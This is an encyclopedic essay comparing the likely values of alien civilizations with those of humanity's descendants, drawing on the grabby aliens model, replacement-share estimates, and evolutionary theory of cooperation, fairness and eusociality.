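# The likely values of alien civilizations compared with those of humanity's descendants

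## What is being compared, and why it matters who else would settle the stars

Whether alien civilizations would have better or worse values than humanity's descendants is a question in ethics and in the study of the very long-term future. It concerns what aliens who might spread beyond their home star would want, and what they would do with the matter and energy they reached. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so the evidence is indirect and comes from evolutionary theory, the behaviour of animals and human societies, cosmology, and many personal estimates.

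The comparison matters in practice because aliens might settle places that humanity's descendants could otherwise settle. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the term "affectable universe" for everything that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach. This region is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and holds about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those now observable. A space-faring civilization, meaning a biological or artificial one that settles other star systems, might eventually use a large part of it. If humanity went extinct, the region would stay empty unless aliens settled it. Buhler (2023), in *The (Short) Case for Predicting What Aliens Value*, points out that if aliens would settle it, the importance of preventing extinction depends on whose priorities one prefers, for instance on whether aliens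 would care more or less about suffering than humanity's descendants would.

### What "alien values" can mean

A civilization's "values" can mean at least three things. Evolved dispositions are a species' inherited tendencies, such as care for offspring or anger at cheats. Social values are the norms and ideals that members of a technological society teach one another, which can conflict with those dispositions. Settlers' goals are the goals of whoever or whatever eventually settles other stars, perhaps remote descendants or machines.

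A species' inherited preferences, its laws and the actions of its probes can reflect different values. Humans inherited a strong preference for kin but went on to write laws that protect strangers, and a fleet of probes that one faction launched with fixed instructions might follow neither. Value drift, which is change in a civilization's values that its earlier members did not choose, weakens the connection further over time. Ord remarks that over billions of years it could go so far that one might be tempted to say new civilizations had replaced the original one. Lock-in, a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time, would stop the drift, but it might fix the values of whoever held power at that moment.

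Only settlers' goals bear directly on what happens to distant galaxies. Evolved dispositions and social values matter as clues to those goals, and we have better evidence about the clues than about the goals themselves. Biologists can compare the dispositions of thousands of animal species, and historians can compare many human societies, but nobody has ever observed a settler of another star.

"Better" and "worse" need a standard too. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone values. On that view, humans and aliens can both be wrong, and the aliens might be less wrong. Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such truths, so moral judgment rests on the attitudes of valuing agents. The researcher Michael St Jules took the anti-realist side in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett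 (2025). He saw little reason to expect people to converge on one moral view if no moral truths hold independently of anyone's stance. An anti-realist who ranks two futures therefore has to say whose attitudes the ranking is based on.

### A model of expanding civilizations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known quantitative case for expecting other civilizations to settle the stars. It models "grabby", or expansionist, civilizations, which keep spreading through space and change what they occupy. In the model, they all spread at the same speed, visibly alter their territory, and last unless another such civilization displaces them. No new one arises inside territory that another already holds.

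Humanity appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, which looks early if advanced life has to pass n "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet has passed all of them by time t then grows as t to the power n. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value for n, partly from the timing of events in Earth's history. At n = 6, a planet with twice the time has 64 times the chance, so most advanced life should appear late, on planets of small stars that outlast the Sun, some of which last two thousand times as long. Even if no planet stays suitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity falls roughly within the first tenth of arrivals at n = 6. If planets can stay suitable for more than a trillion years, it falls within the first hundredth.

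Hanson and colleagues explain this by a deadline. If expansionist civilizations will soon fill the universe, other civilizations can arise independently only before then, and humanity's date is ordinary among those that do. The model has three adjustable numbers. Earth's history gives a range for n. Humanity's own date, treated as a typical starting date, fixes how often expansionist civilizations arise. The empty sky constrains how fast they spread, since we would see slow spreaders as large altered patches, while very fast ones arrive soon after their light does, leaving little time to see them.

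Given these inputs, expansionist civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will end up with between 10^5 and 3×10^7 galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates don't depend on what the aliens want. Hanson and colleagues call individual motives "mostly irrelevant" to the selection effect that favours expansion, and they assume nothing about whether civilizations that meet will fight or keep a peaceful border.

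The model may be right, but humanity's early date is weak evidence for it. The inference has the same form and the same flaw as the doomsday argument, which concludes that human history will be short because people alive today have a low birth rank. The date is informative only to someone who starts out knowing the physics and history of the stars but not humanity's place in that history. Nobody has been in that position, and it is very hard to say how probable the model would seem to someone who was. Without that prior probability, showing that the model makes an early date more likely does little to establish that the model is true.

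The choice of comparison class can also reverse the result. Humanity's early date favours the model if humanity is compared only with civilizations that arise in unoccupied space. It counts against the model if humans are compared with all intelligent observers, because in a universe full of expansionist civilizations nearly every observer would live later than humans do, and inside one of those civilizations. The hypothesis also requires several conditions to hold together. The civilizations have to expand quickly, last, be visible, and prevent others from arising in their territory, and they have to appear on the right timetable.

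Visibility is perhaps the most doubtful of these. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry could spread without our seeing it. In that case, the absence of visible aliens is evidence against galaxy-scale energy harvesting but not against expansion. The high expansion speed that Hanson and colleagues infer from that absence would then lose much of its support.

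### How much others would take in humanity's place

For comparing values, the important output of such models is the replacement share, the fraction of the resources humanity would have used that other civilizations would use if humanity did not. Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, puts it at 84% as a best guess and 64% as a conservative one. Both figures come from earlier work rather than a new simulation. Riché got the 84% by measuring pixel areas on a graph in Cook (2022), *Replicating and Extending the Grabby Aliens Model*. The 64% comes from Finnveden (2019), *Quantifying Anthropic Effects on the Fermi Paradox*. Finnveden was less certain, estimating that aliens would on average occupy between 30% and 95% of space in humanity's absence.

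Both of Riché's figures depend on a theory of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what an act causes, while under evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what the act is evidence for. A large enough universe contains exact copies of humanity, and a choice made here is evidence that the copies make the same choice. Riché needs just a weak version of evidential decision theory, in which only exact copies count. Counting them changes how much each possible universe matters to the decision, but not where the aliens are.

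In an example with invented round numbers, two universes seem equally likely. In the empty one, humanity would have 20 billion galaxies to itself and nobody would replace it. In the crowded one, a thousand civilizations share the same volume, so humanity would get 20 million galaxies, and its neighbours would take nearly all of them if it disappeared. For someone who counts only humanity's own galaxies, almost everything at stake lies in the empty universe, and the weighted replacement share is about 0.1%. But the crowded universe plausibly contains a thousand times as many copies of humanity. If their galaxies count as well, the two universes carry equal weight and the share rises to about one half. If the empty universe is emptier still, with most volumes of that size holding no civilization at all, copies there are rarer and the share climbs towards 1. However, an exact copy has to see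 an empty sky, as humans do, and fewer civilizations would see one in a crowded universe, which lowers the share.

Under causal decision theory alone, Riché finds the claim that others would take most of the resources "mostly incorrect". The upper bounds are then 50% using Cook's results and 1% using Finnveden's. The 84% figure therefore applies only if the reader accepts the evidential step.

Other corrections are smaller. Some stars will burn out while latecomers are on their way, which by Riché's rough guess lowers 84% to about 79%. Earth might produce another technological species after humans, which would raise the share. By Ord's figures, starting 100 million years later would put only about 2% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. But in the debate that Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought it reasonably plausible that evolution does not tend to produce cumulative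 technological culture again.

Ord, by contrast, thinks humanity is more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, though he wrote in a 2023 comment that company remains "quite a plausible possibility" (quoted in Riché, 2025, *Longtermist Implications of Aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*). *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives some of the reasoning behind such a view. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying their best guesses for several uncertain factors. The paper's toy case has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guesses predict 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, yet sampling the full ranges leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time. When Sandberg and colleagues resampled published estimates in this way, they got a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and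 a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The 10% figure is well short of Ord's "more likely", but the published estimates probably understate the uncertainty about how life begins, which the paper puts at 200 orders of magnitude or more.

Ord and Riché disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ord gives an unweighted probability, while Riché weights possible universes by what copies of humanity could affect in them, so someone could accept both. Even if humanity were alone in the affectable universe, the replacement share would not be exactly zero. Ord shows that a civilization starting now could reach some of the same galaxies as humanity from up to twice the affectable universe's radius away, and a sphere of that size has eight times the volume.

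### Putting a value on human expansion

A short formula shows where alien values enter:

Value added by human expansion = R × (uH − s × uA)

R is the amount of resources humanity would use if it expanded, and s, the replacement share, is the fraction of those resources that aliens would use if it did not. Each unit of resources yields a value of uH under a human-descended civilization (any future civilization, biological or digital, that grows out of humanity and keeps some continuity with human values) and uA under the aliens. If humanity expands, the resources yield R × uH. If it does not, aliens get s × R × uA from their share and the rest lies idle. The formula is the difference between these two outcomes.

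It simplifies by assuming that idle matter has no value and that twice the resources yield twice the value, and by leaving out war and trade between civilizations that meet. R and s vary together, as the two invented universes showed, so s has to be an average weighted by the resources at stake. The table sets uH at 1 and gives the value added as a multiple of R.

| Value per unit under aliens (uA) | s = 0.01 | s = 0.64 | s = 0.84 |
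|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| −0.2 | 1.002 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

At a replacement share of 0.84, if aliens do as well as humans, human expansion is worth 0.16R, where R is its value in an empty universe. If they do half as well, it is worth 0.58R. If what they create is somewhat worse than nothing, it is worth about 1.17R, because it also keeps them out of the territory. If uA exceeds about 1.19, human expansion makes things worse. At a replacement share of 0.01, alien values hardly matter, and someone who expects humanity to be alone and reasons causally can mostly ignore them.

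Views on uA differ. Riché's working hypothesis is that uA is close to uH, mainly because selection may narrow the range of civilizations that expand and because so little is known about what difference human ancestry makes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive*, thought that other settlers, alien or not, may well be worse in expectation. uH is no more certain, and a misaligned AI, one that takes control and pursues goals its makers would reject on reflection, would need a separate estimate.

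### A sample of one

Any estimate of uA has to be extrapolated from a single technological species. Anthony DiGiovanni made this point in 2021, in a passage that Riché quotes, and cited human behavior that supports both higher and lower estimates. People have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers and partly to animals. They have also built factory farms, committed genocide, and shown a degree of planned aggression unique among primates.

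Humans are social primates with long childhoods and grasping hands, but from one case we cannot tell which of these traits are necessary for building spacecraft and which are accidents of human history. Humanity is also not a random sample of technological species, since any species able to ask what such species are like will have itself as an example, however unusual it is.

One response, Riché's starting point, is to treat humanity as typical until there is evidence otherwise, and so to begin with uA equal to uH. This gives a central guess but not the spread around it. It is also ambiguous if people alive today can raise or lower uH, because it doesn't specify which possible human future the aliens should match.

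Sandberg and colleagues object to explanations of the empty sky that rely on a motive all aliens share, because even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still be conspicuous. An estimate of uA requires only an average over the civilizations that would take humanity's place, not a universal motive. A few civilizations that spread very widely could dominate that average even if most aliens were nothing like them.

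## How natural selection produces cooperation, fairness and empathy

We have only one civilization to study, but evolutionary theory can partly make up for this, because natural selection acts on anything that reproduces and passes on varying traits. On Earth, it has produced cooperation in lineages as distant as social insects and primates, and aliens may have evolved cooperation for the same reasons. Aliens that cooperate with each other may still not care about anyone outside their group, and whether they do bears more directly on uA, the value aliens would create with each unit of resources.

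### Five routes to cooperation

Cooperation puzzles evolutionary theorists because helping others reduces the helper's own reproductive success, or fitness. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) defines a cooperator as an individual that gives another a benefit, b, at a cost, c, to itself, and a defector as one that gives no benefit and bears no cost. Nowak measures cost and benefit in fitness, and allows reproduction to be cultural as well as genetic.

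Suppose a population of N = 101 has i = 51 cooperators, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In each meeting, a cooperator gives up c = 1 unit of fitness to give the other individual b = 5. A cooperator's average fitness is then b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c = 1.5, while a defector's is bi/(N − 1) = 2.55. Defectors have the higher fitness in any mixture, so cooperators decline until none are left. Everyone is then worse off than if all had cooperated, with an average fitness of 0 instead of 4.

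Cooperators can persist if their help goes mostly to other cooperators. Nowak describes five ways this can happen and derives the benefit-to-cost ratio each requires.

| Route | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | If b = 5 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | b/c > 1/r | r is relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent | r must exceed 0.2, which siblings (1/2) satisfy and cousins (1/8) do not |
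| Direct reciprocity | b/c > 1/w | w is the probability that the same two individuals meet again | w must exceed 0.2 |
| Indirect reciprocity | b/c > 1/q | q is the probability of knowing another individual's reputation | q must exceed 0.2 |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | k is the average number of neighbours | k must be below 5 |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups | groups of up to 20 work if there are more than 5 of them |

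Under kin selection, a gene for helping spreads because the relatives who receive the help often carry it too. In a network, cooperators with few neighbours can form clusters and exchange benefits that most defectors cannot reach. In Nowak's model of group selection, defectors reproduce faster than cooperators inside every mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. Each time a group splits, another dies out. The model's simple condition for group selection to favour cooperation holds when selection is weak and splits are rare.

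To see how direct reciprocity works, suppose w = 0.5, so that a pair meets 1/(1 − w) = 2 times on average. Cooperators play tit-for-tat, helping at the first meeting and then copying the partner's last move. Two of them earn 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 each. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns only 5, all at the first meeting, so defectors do worse than cooperators in a population of tit-for-tat players. But a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors does worse than they do, because it loses 1 to each partner, while two defectors earn 0. With these payoffs, cooperators spread only once they exceed a quarter of the population. At w = 0.1 they never spread, because two of them would earn only about 4.4 each, less than the 5 a defector earns from a cooperator.

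The table's conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity are therefore enough to keep cooperation going once it is common, but starting it requires stricter ones. With b/c = 5, for example, w must exceed about 0.43 for a single tit-for-tat player to have a better-than-random chance of taking over a population of defectors.

Mistakes also cause trouble, since one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of retaliation. A generous version of the strategy recovers from errors by forgiving a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or 0.8 here. Nowak concludes that natural selection can promote forgiveness. Punishment can raise the level of cooperation, but every evolutionary model of it that Nowak knew of also relied on reputation, groups or networks.

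### Which conditions depend on Earth

None of the five conditions refers to DNA, brains or anything else peculiar to Earth, but Earth's biology affects the values of their variables. Full siblings share a gene with probability 1/2 because each parent passes on half of its genes, whereas in a clonal species the probability would be 1. Lifespan and mobility affect w, and the way offspring disperse affects k, n and m. Direct reciprocity also requires individuals to be able to tell how a partner behaved last time.

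Indirect reciprocity has the heaviest requirements, because individuals have to keep track of how others treated third parties, and Nowak thinks they need language to do it. Simple forms occur in animals, but only humans seem to have the full form, and Nowak presumes that selection for it was decisive in the evolution of human intelligence. If that is right, a talking, tool-making alien species would quite likely have evolved it too. However, the evidence linking indirect reciprocity to intelligence comes only from humans.

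Building spacecraft presumably takes a great deal of coordinated, specialised work, so the ancestors of any species that builds them probably evolved cooperation by at least one route. We can't tell from the theory which one. A species that evolved cooperation through relatedness alone might never have needed reputations, bargains or trust between unrelated individuals.

### How fair division can evolve

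Cooperators also have to divide what they produce, and kin selection does not explain why anyone would insist on a fair share. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains that in models of kin selection, a single number, relatedness, determines how much an individual will sacrifice for another. That number alone can't explain why someone who dislikes inequality is generous to a person who has less but spiteful to the same person when that person has more.

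Researchers usually study fairness with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. According to *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, people most often offer half and usually reject offers below 30%. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any offer, so proposers would offer next to nothing.

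Biologists do not agree on how natural selection produces cooperation, fairness and empathy. *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, by Stéphane Debove, Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André, reviews 36 theoretical models from three decades and sorts them into six families. Some of the best-known results are fragile, and *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2023) traces two of them to a bias in how the models generate mutations.

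Debove, Baumard and André favour partner choice as the explanation. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (2015), they simulated a population of strong and weak individuals who met at random and could produce something together. When a strong individual met a weak one, the strong one always proposed how to split the product. The weak one could refuse and look for another partner, losing only time. Strong individuals initially offered the weak nothing. Over thousands of generations, their offers rose to nearly half if finding a new partner was quick compared with the length of an interaction, but stayed very low if the search took long.

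Strong individuals' offers rise because weak individuals can reject low ones and find other partners. When two weak individuals meet, each is equally likely to be the proposer, so each can expect half on average. A weak individual who can easily find another weak one therefore has no reason to accept less than half from a strong one. The result held when only 5% of the population was weak, and nearly equal splits evolved in populations as small as 50.

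But in this model, strength gives an advantage only within a pair. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that fairness could not evolve if the strong could force the weak to interact with them. They expect such coercion to take a lot of effort, because the strong would have to spend most of their time guarding others. They also speculate that the difficulty of choosing new partners might help to explain the despotism and slavery of some farming and herding societies. So even among humans, the conditions for this kind of fairness have not always held.

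One explanation of why humans are unusually fair could also apply to aliens. Two weak humans can often produce as much together as a weak and a strong one, whereas in most other species a strong partner provides something a weak one can't, such as protection or territory. Tools plausibly make strength less important on any planet, which would favour fairness among technological aliens, provided individuals can change partners.

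Fairness that evolves through partner choice rewards individuals in proportion to what they contribute. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) models a population in which some individuals produce twice as much as others. When individuals could easily choose partners, the more productive member of a mixed pair ended up with 66% of what the pair produced and the less productive member with 33%. Equal contributors would therefore split equally, and by the same logic someone who contributes nothing is owed nothing. Aliens whose sense of fairness evolved this way might be scrupulously fair to useful partners but see nothing unfair in clearing a planet of its animals.

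### Evidence from animals

If cooperation tends to produce a sense of fairness, other cooperative animals should show some of it. The most famous evidence is Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal's experiment, *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), in which pairs of female brown capuchin monkeys exchanged tokens with an experimenter for food. *Yerkes study* (Duncan 2003) reports that subjects completed 95% of exchanges when both monkeys received cucumber. They completed 60% when the partner received a grape, which capuchins prefer, for the same work, and 20% when the partner received the grape for less work.

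In a control condition, the experimenter put the better food in an empty cage, and the subjects completed only 55% of exchanges. They refused about as often as when another monkey got the grape, so disappointment at missing a better food could explain many of the refusals. Disappointment alone doesn't easily explain the drop to 20%.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, tested the two explanations on a much larger scale by pooling raw data from 23 experiments, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. Drawing an animal's attention to a better food raised its odds of refusing a worse one by about two thirds. In the 17 studies that allowed the comparison, giving the better food to a partner had no detectable further effect. The estimate was almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from odds about a third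 lower to odds about 40% higher. Humans in equivalent experiments do react to how the partner is treated, beyond their own disappointment.

This is strong evidence against a widespread animal aversion to unequal rewards, at least in this kind of task, but it doesn't rule out an aversion in some species. For capuchins, the estimate is based on 30 animals and leans towards an effect of inequity, but its interval includes zero. Ritov and colleagues also left out experiments on dogs, which measure behaviour differently. Dogs stop offering a paw if they get nothing while a partner gets a reward, though *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms* proposes a simpler cause, that dogs may be responding to whether the reward seems attainable. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) reports two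 studies that suggest an aversion to inequity in one of humanity's closest relatives.

The evidence for reciprocity is firmer than the evidence for inequity aversion. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* reports that capuchins have returned favours in food sharing across repeated experiments. Their reactions to inequity, however, vary with apparently minor details of the set-up. It would be reasonable to expect reciprocity in many alien species, but to be much less sure that they would compare shares. Ritov and colleagues point out that many cooperative animals may divide benefits through dominance instead, and that some species may lack the memory and inference needed to track who got what and who could have got more.

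Some animals also help each other. In an experiment that Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues introduced in 2011, a free rat can open a door to release another rat trapped in a restrainer. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door, and found that they opened it more often and faster when the restrainer held a cagemate than when it was empty. The cagemate therefore matters to them, but a rat that wanted company would act the same way as one that wanted to end another's distress. Researchers still disagree about which motive explains the behavior, and *Animal empathy reconsidered* leaves open whether rescue amounts to full empathy.

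Grey parrots help each other but do not seem to be averse to unequal rewards. In *Parrots Voluntarily Help Each Other to Obtain Food Rewards*, Brucks and von Bayern (2020) gave parrots tokens that only a neighbour could trade for food. Grey parrots passed tokens to the neighbour, although they got nothing in return at the time, and blue-headed macaws mostly did not. *Parrots do not show inequity aversion* reports no aversion to unequal rewards in either species. An alien species could likewise have one of these traits and lack the other.

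### Shared norms in human societies

Attitudes to cooperation vary less among human societies than among animal species. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' property. They found 962 judgments, of which 961 were favourable.

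All 60 societies consist of one species with a common ancestry, so for predicting alien values, their striking agreement is close to a single observation. The list also contains little that would protect outsiders. A society could approve of all seven behaviours and still massacre its neighbours, and bravery and group loyalty might even help it do so.

### What biologists infer about aliens

In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection would operate wherever there is complex life, and that alien animals would face familiar problems of feeding, moving and communicating. He expects social living to be one of the recurring solutions. In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2017), the psychologists Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller look for universal adaptations in search, aversion and signalling. The ancestors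 of any intelligent organism had to find resources, avoid dangers and influence others, and Todd and Miller expect traces of those abilities to persist in more abstract thought.

These inferences are about aliens' abilities, and *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* notes that this field does not focus on their moral preferences. For example, even if we can predict that aliens avoid what injures them, we can't work out from that whether they mind injuring others. The inferences also concern evolved organisms rather than eventual settlers.

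### From cooperation to concern for strangers

Experiments with rats show how help can extend beyond companions. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain but not of a different strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain later helped strangers of that strain but not of their own.

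The rats appear to rely on familiarity, which in the wild would usually accompany kinship or group membership. A rough cue like this can lead an animal to help individuals that aren't close relatives and may never repay it, or to exclude others for no good reason.

The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares's account of why humans care so widely about others depends on natural selection being imprecise. He argues that human ancestors relied on individuals outside their families but could not work out how much each interaction was worth to their reproduction, so evolution left them with broad feelings towards others. Human circumstances then changed too quickly for selection to narrow those feelings. Soares is unsure how often this combination occurs elsewhere. He tentatively guesses that many aliens would be grudging trading partners who would kill humanity if it were weaker, and that a smaller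 fraction would be friendly.

The rat experiments fit the point about limited calculation, and so does the simplest strategy for indirect reciprocity. In Nowak's model, a cooperator helps anyone not known to be a defector, including strangers. But reputation can also narrow concern. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) reports a simulation in which the norm that evolved gives a good reputation to those who help the good or refuse to help the bad, and a bad reputation to those who help the bad. A society with this norm could cooperate very well and still penalise anyone who helped an outcast out of pity.

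Intelligence poses another problem for Soares's account. If selection for managing reputations made human ancestors smarter, it also made them better at judging who would return a favor, which made indiscriminate warmth less useful. A species that spent longer at this stage than humans did might have ended up both smarter and less warm. But individuals who help without visibly calculating may be more attractive partners, because they are less likely to desert when helping no longer benefits them. Partner choice could then favor real affection even among very intelligent animals. Nobody has measured which of these pressures is stronger.

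Soares's point about speed is the hardest to test. Humans went from small bands to spaceflight quickly by evolutionary standards, but we have no second species to show whether a slower path would have narrowed their concern. Soares built his account to explain the one case we know, so its fit with that case is weak evidence that it would predict others. It still gives a reason not to assume that wide concern comes automatically with cooperation, because in his account wide concern requires several conditions to hold at once.

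### Similar behaviour, different terminal values

Nowak's conditions concern behaviour, and very different motives can produce the same behaviour. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies all five mechanisms to tumours, whose cells presumably want nothing. Among agents that do have goals, "empathy" can mean much less than it usually does. Iranzo, Floría and colleagues (2012), in *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game*, call players empathic if they offer what they would themselves accept, and find that selection can favour such players when they interact with only part of the population. A player could follow that rule without caring whether the other suffers.

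Different species might therefore evolve the same social functions, such as dependable exchange between unrelated individuals, but different terminal values, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Members of one species might keep agreements because they are fond of their partners, while members of another feel no fondness and keep agreements because they fear a bad reputation. An observer would struggle to tell the two species apart as long as partners are useful and others are watching.

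The difference between these motives would show when the conditions for cooperation no longer hold. Suppose settlers from each species reach a planet whose animals can neither repay them nor resist, and nobody at home will ever find out how they treat the animals. In Nowak's terms, w and q are close to zero, and the animals have no other partners. Fear of a bad reputation would not protect them. Fondness might, if it extends to creatures so unlike the settlers' usual partners, but the rats freed only familiar strains, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

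## What intelligent species from other lineages might value

Two species that cooperate equally well may have different motives for doing so because of their different ancestry. Darwin argued in *Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect approached the human level. He reasoned that a desire such as hunger is intense but brief, and hard to recall vividly once satisfied, whereas attachment to companions is always present. An intelligent animal that deserted its companions for a meal would therefore remember the desertion long after its hunger had gone, and feel dissatisfied with itself. Language would then let the community tell each member what it expected, and habit would strengthen obedience.

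Darwin thought that different consciences could approve of different things. He argued that if people lived under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a "superior bee" would want a milder solution. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had resorted to female infanticide. The two men disagreed about whether reflection would soften an inherited instinct.

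### Eusocial species

In eusocial species, such as ants, honeybees, termites and naked mole-rats, some individuals specialise in helping others to reproduce. Ants, bees and wasps are also haplodiploid, which means females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of genes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one. Workers in most of these species cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which become sons.

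Under haplodiploidy, a father has one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share all their paternal genes and, on average, half their maternal ones, so their relatedness is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. A worker's brother has no father, so he carries none of her paternal genes and half of her maternal ones, and her relatedness to him is ¼. Her relatedness to a full sister's son is half of ¾, or ⅜. Half-sisters with different fathers are related by only ¼, so her relatedness to a half-sister's son is ⅛. If the queen mates equally with n males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is ⅛ + 1/(4n).

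| Who laid the male egg | Queen mated once | Queen mated twice | Queen mated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker herself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another worker | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker is always most closely related to her own sons. *Inclusive fitness theory* (Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster, 2001) explains that her interest in other workers' eggs depends on how often the queen has mated. If the queen has mated once, a worker is more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers and has no genetic reason to stop her sisters from laying. If the queen has mated more than twice, the worker is more closely related to her brothers, and selection can favour killing her nephews. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, and their workers do eat one another's eggs, which biologists call worker policing.

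The wider evidence only partly fits this explanation. *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) notes that biologists have found policing in every species studied whose queens mate several times, but also in about 20% of those whose queens mate once. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compares 50 species and finds no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produce. In 43 of those species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of the 43 they produced fewer than a tenth of the males. A later analysis of more than 100 species did find the expected link, but it left much of the variation unexplained.

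The other likely cause is efficiency, since workers who lay eggs do less work. In a mathematical model by Olejarz and colleagues, very small effects of policing on a colony's output can reverse the prediction from relatedness. So even with a complete description of an alien species' genetics, we could not predict whom its members felt entitled to kill without also knowing how much disobedience harmed the group.

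Insect workers also serve the colony partly because other members police them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate that 54% of honeybee workers would lay eggs if nobody stopped them. About 40% do in colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops, but fewer than one in a thousand try in colonies with a queen. Larvae are coerced too. About half of female honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose, but the adults control their food, and only about one in 10,000 does. Some bumblebee workers kill the queen, their mother, and so escape her policing.

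An intelligent species with this history might have crime, guilt and punishment, with having a child among the worst crimes. It would probably not be a single harmonious mind. It would most clearly lack the human values of reproductive freedom and equal standing at birth. Loyalty to the colony might be very strong, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to extend to other colonies.

In the lecture *Comparative Social Theory*, the entomologist Wilson (1979) imagined the ethics of such a species. It opens with a speech by a scholar from a species descended from termites, whose members weigh ten kilograms and write in scent. The scholar regards the termites' moral principles as mostly self-evident and universal. These principles include the love of darkness, the sanctity of the caste system, the evil of reproduction by workers, the rejection of personal rights, and the joy of being eaten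 by one's nestmates when sick or injured. Termite biologists provoke a bitter academic dispute by tracing these principles to termite evolution.

Wilson called this a fantasy, and it is evidence only of what a specialist found conceivable. Still, it shows that a principle can seem self-evident to everyone in a species because they all inherited the same feelings. Philosophers use such cases against moral realism partly for this reason. Termites also show that eusociality does not depend on haplodiploidy, since termites of both sexes have two sets of genes. Biologists once thought that the unusual ¾ relatedness between sisters explained why so many ants, bees and wasps are eusocial, but according to Ratnieks and colleagues, they no longer generally accept this. A worker's low relatedness to her brothers offsets her high relatedness to her sisters, so with equal numbers of each she is related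 to her siblings by ½ on average, the same as to her own sons.

Whether a eusocial species could build spacecraft is harder to judge. Discover's *E. O. Wilson Says Ants Live in Humanlike Civilizations* points out that social insects have farming, warfare and air conditioning despite their tiny brains. But natural selection produced those skills over millions of years, and no individual ant can invent a new nest design. Invention presumably needs a larger brain, and therefore a larger body, than an insect's. The best evidence that larger animals can be eusocial is the naked mole-rat, a mammal that lives in colonies with a single breeding queen. A larger, more intelligent relative seems possible, although no known eusocial animal has come close to human intelligence.

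### Clonal species

Members of a clone are genetically identical apart from mutations, so their relatedness, r, is 1. Nowak's condition for kin selection, b/c > 1/r, then reduces to b > c, so selection can favour any sacrifice that gives a clone-mate more than the helper loses. Dying to save two clone-mates with similar prospects would meet this condition, but dying to save two full siblings would only break even.

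Among clones, conflict over reproduction, which policing suppresses in honeybees, mostly disappears because an individual passes on the same genes whether it or a clone-mate breeds. It would also have little reason to insist on a fair share. A clone-mate's gain helps its genes as much as its own does, so selection would favour giving food to whoever could make the best use of it, even if others starved.

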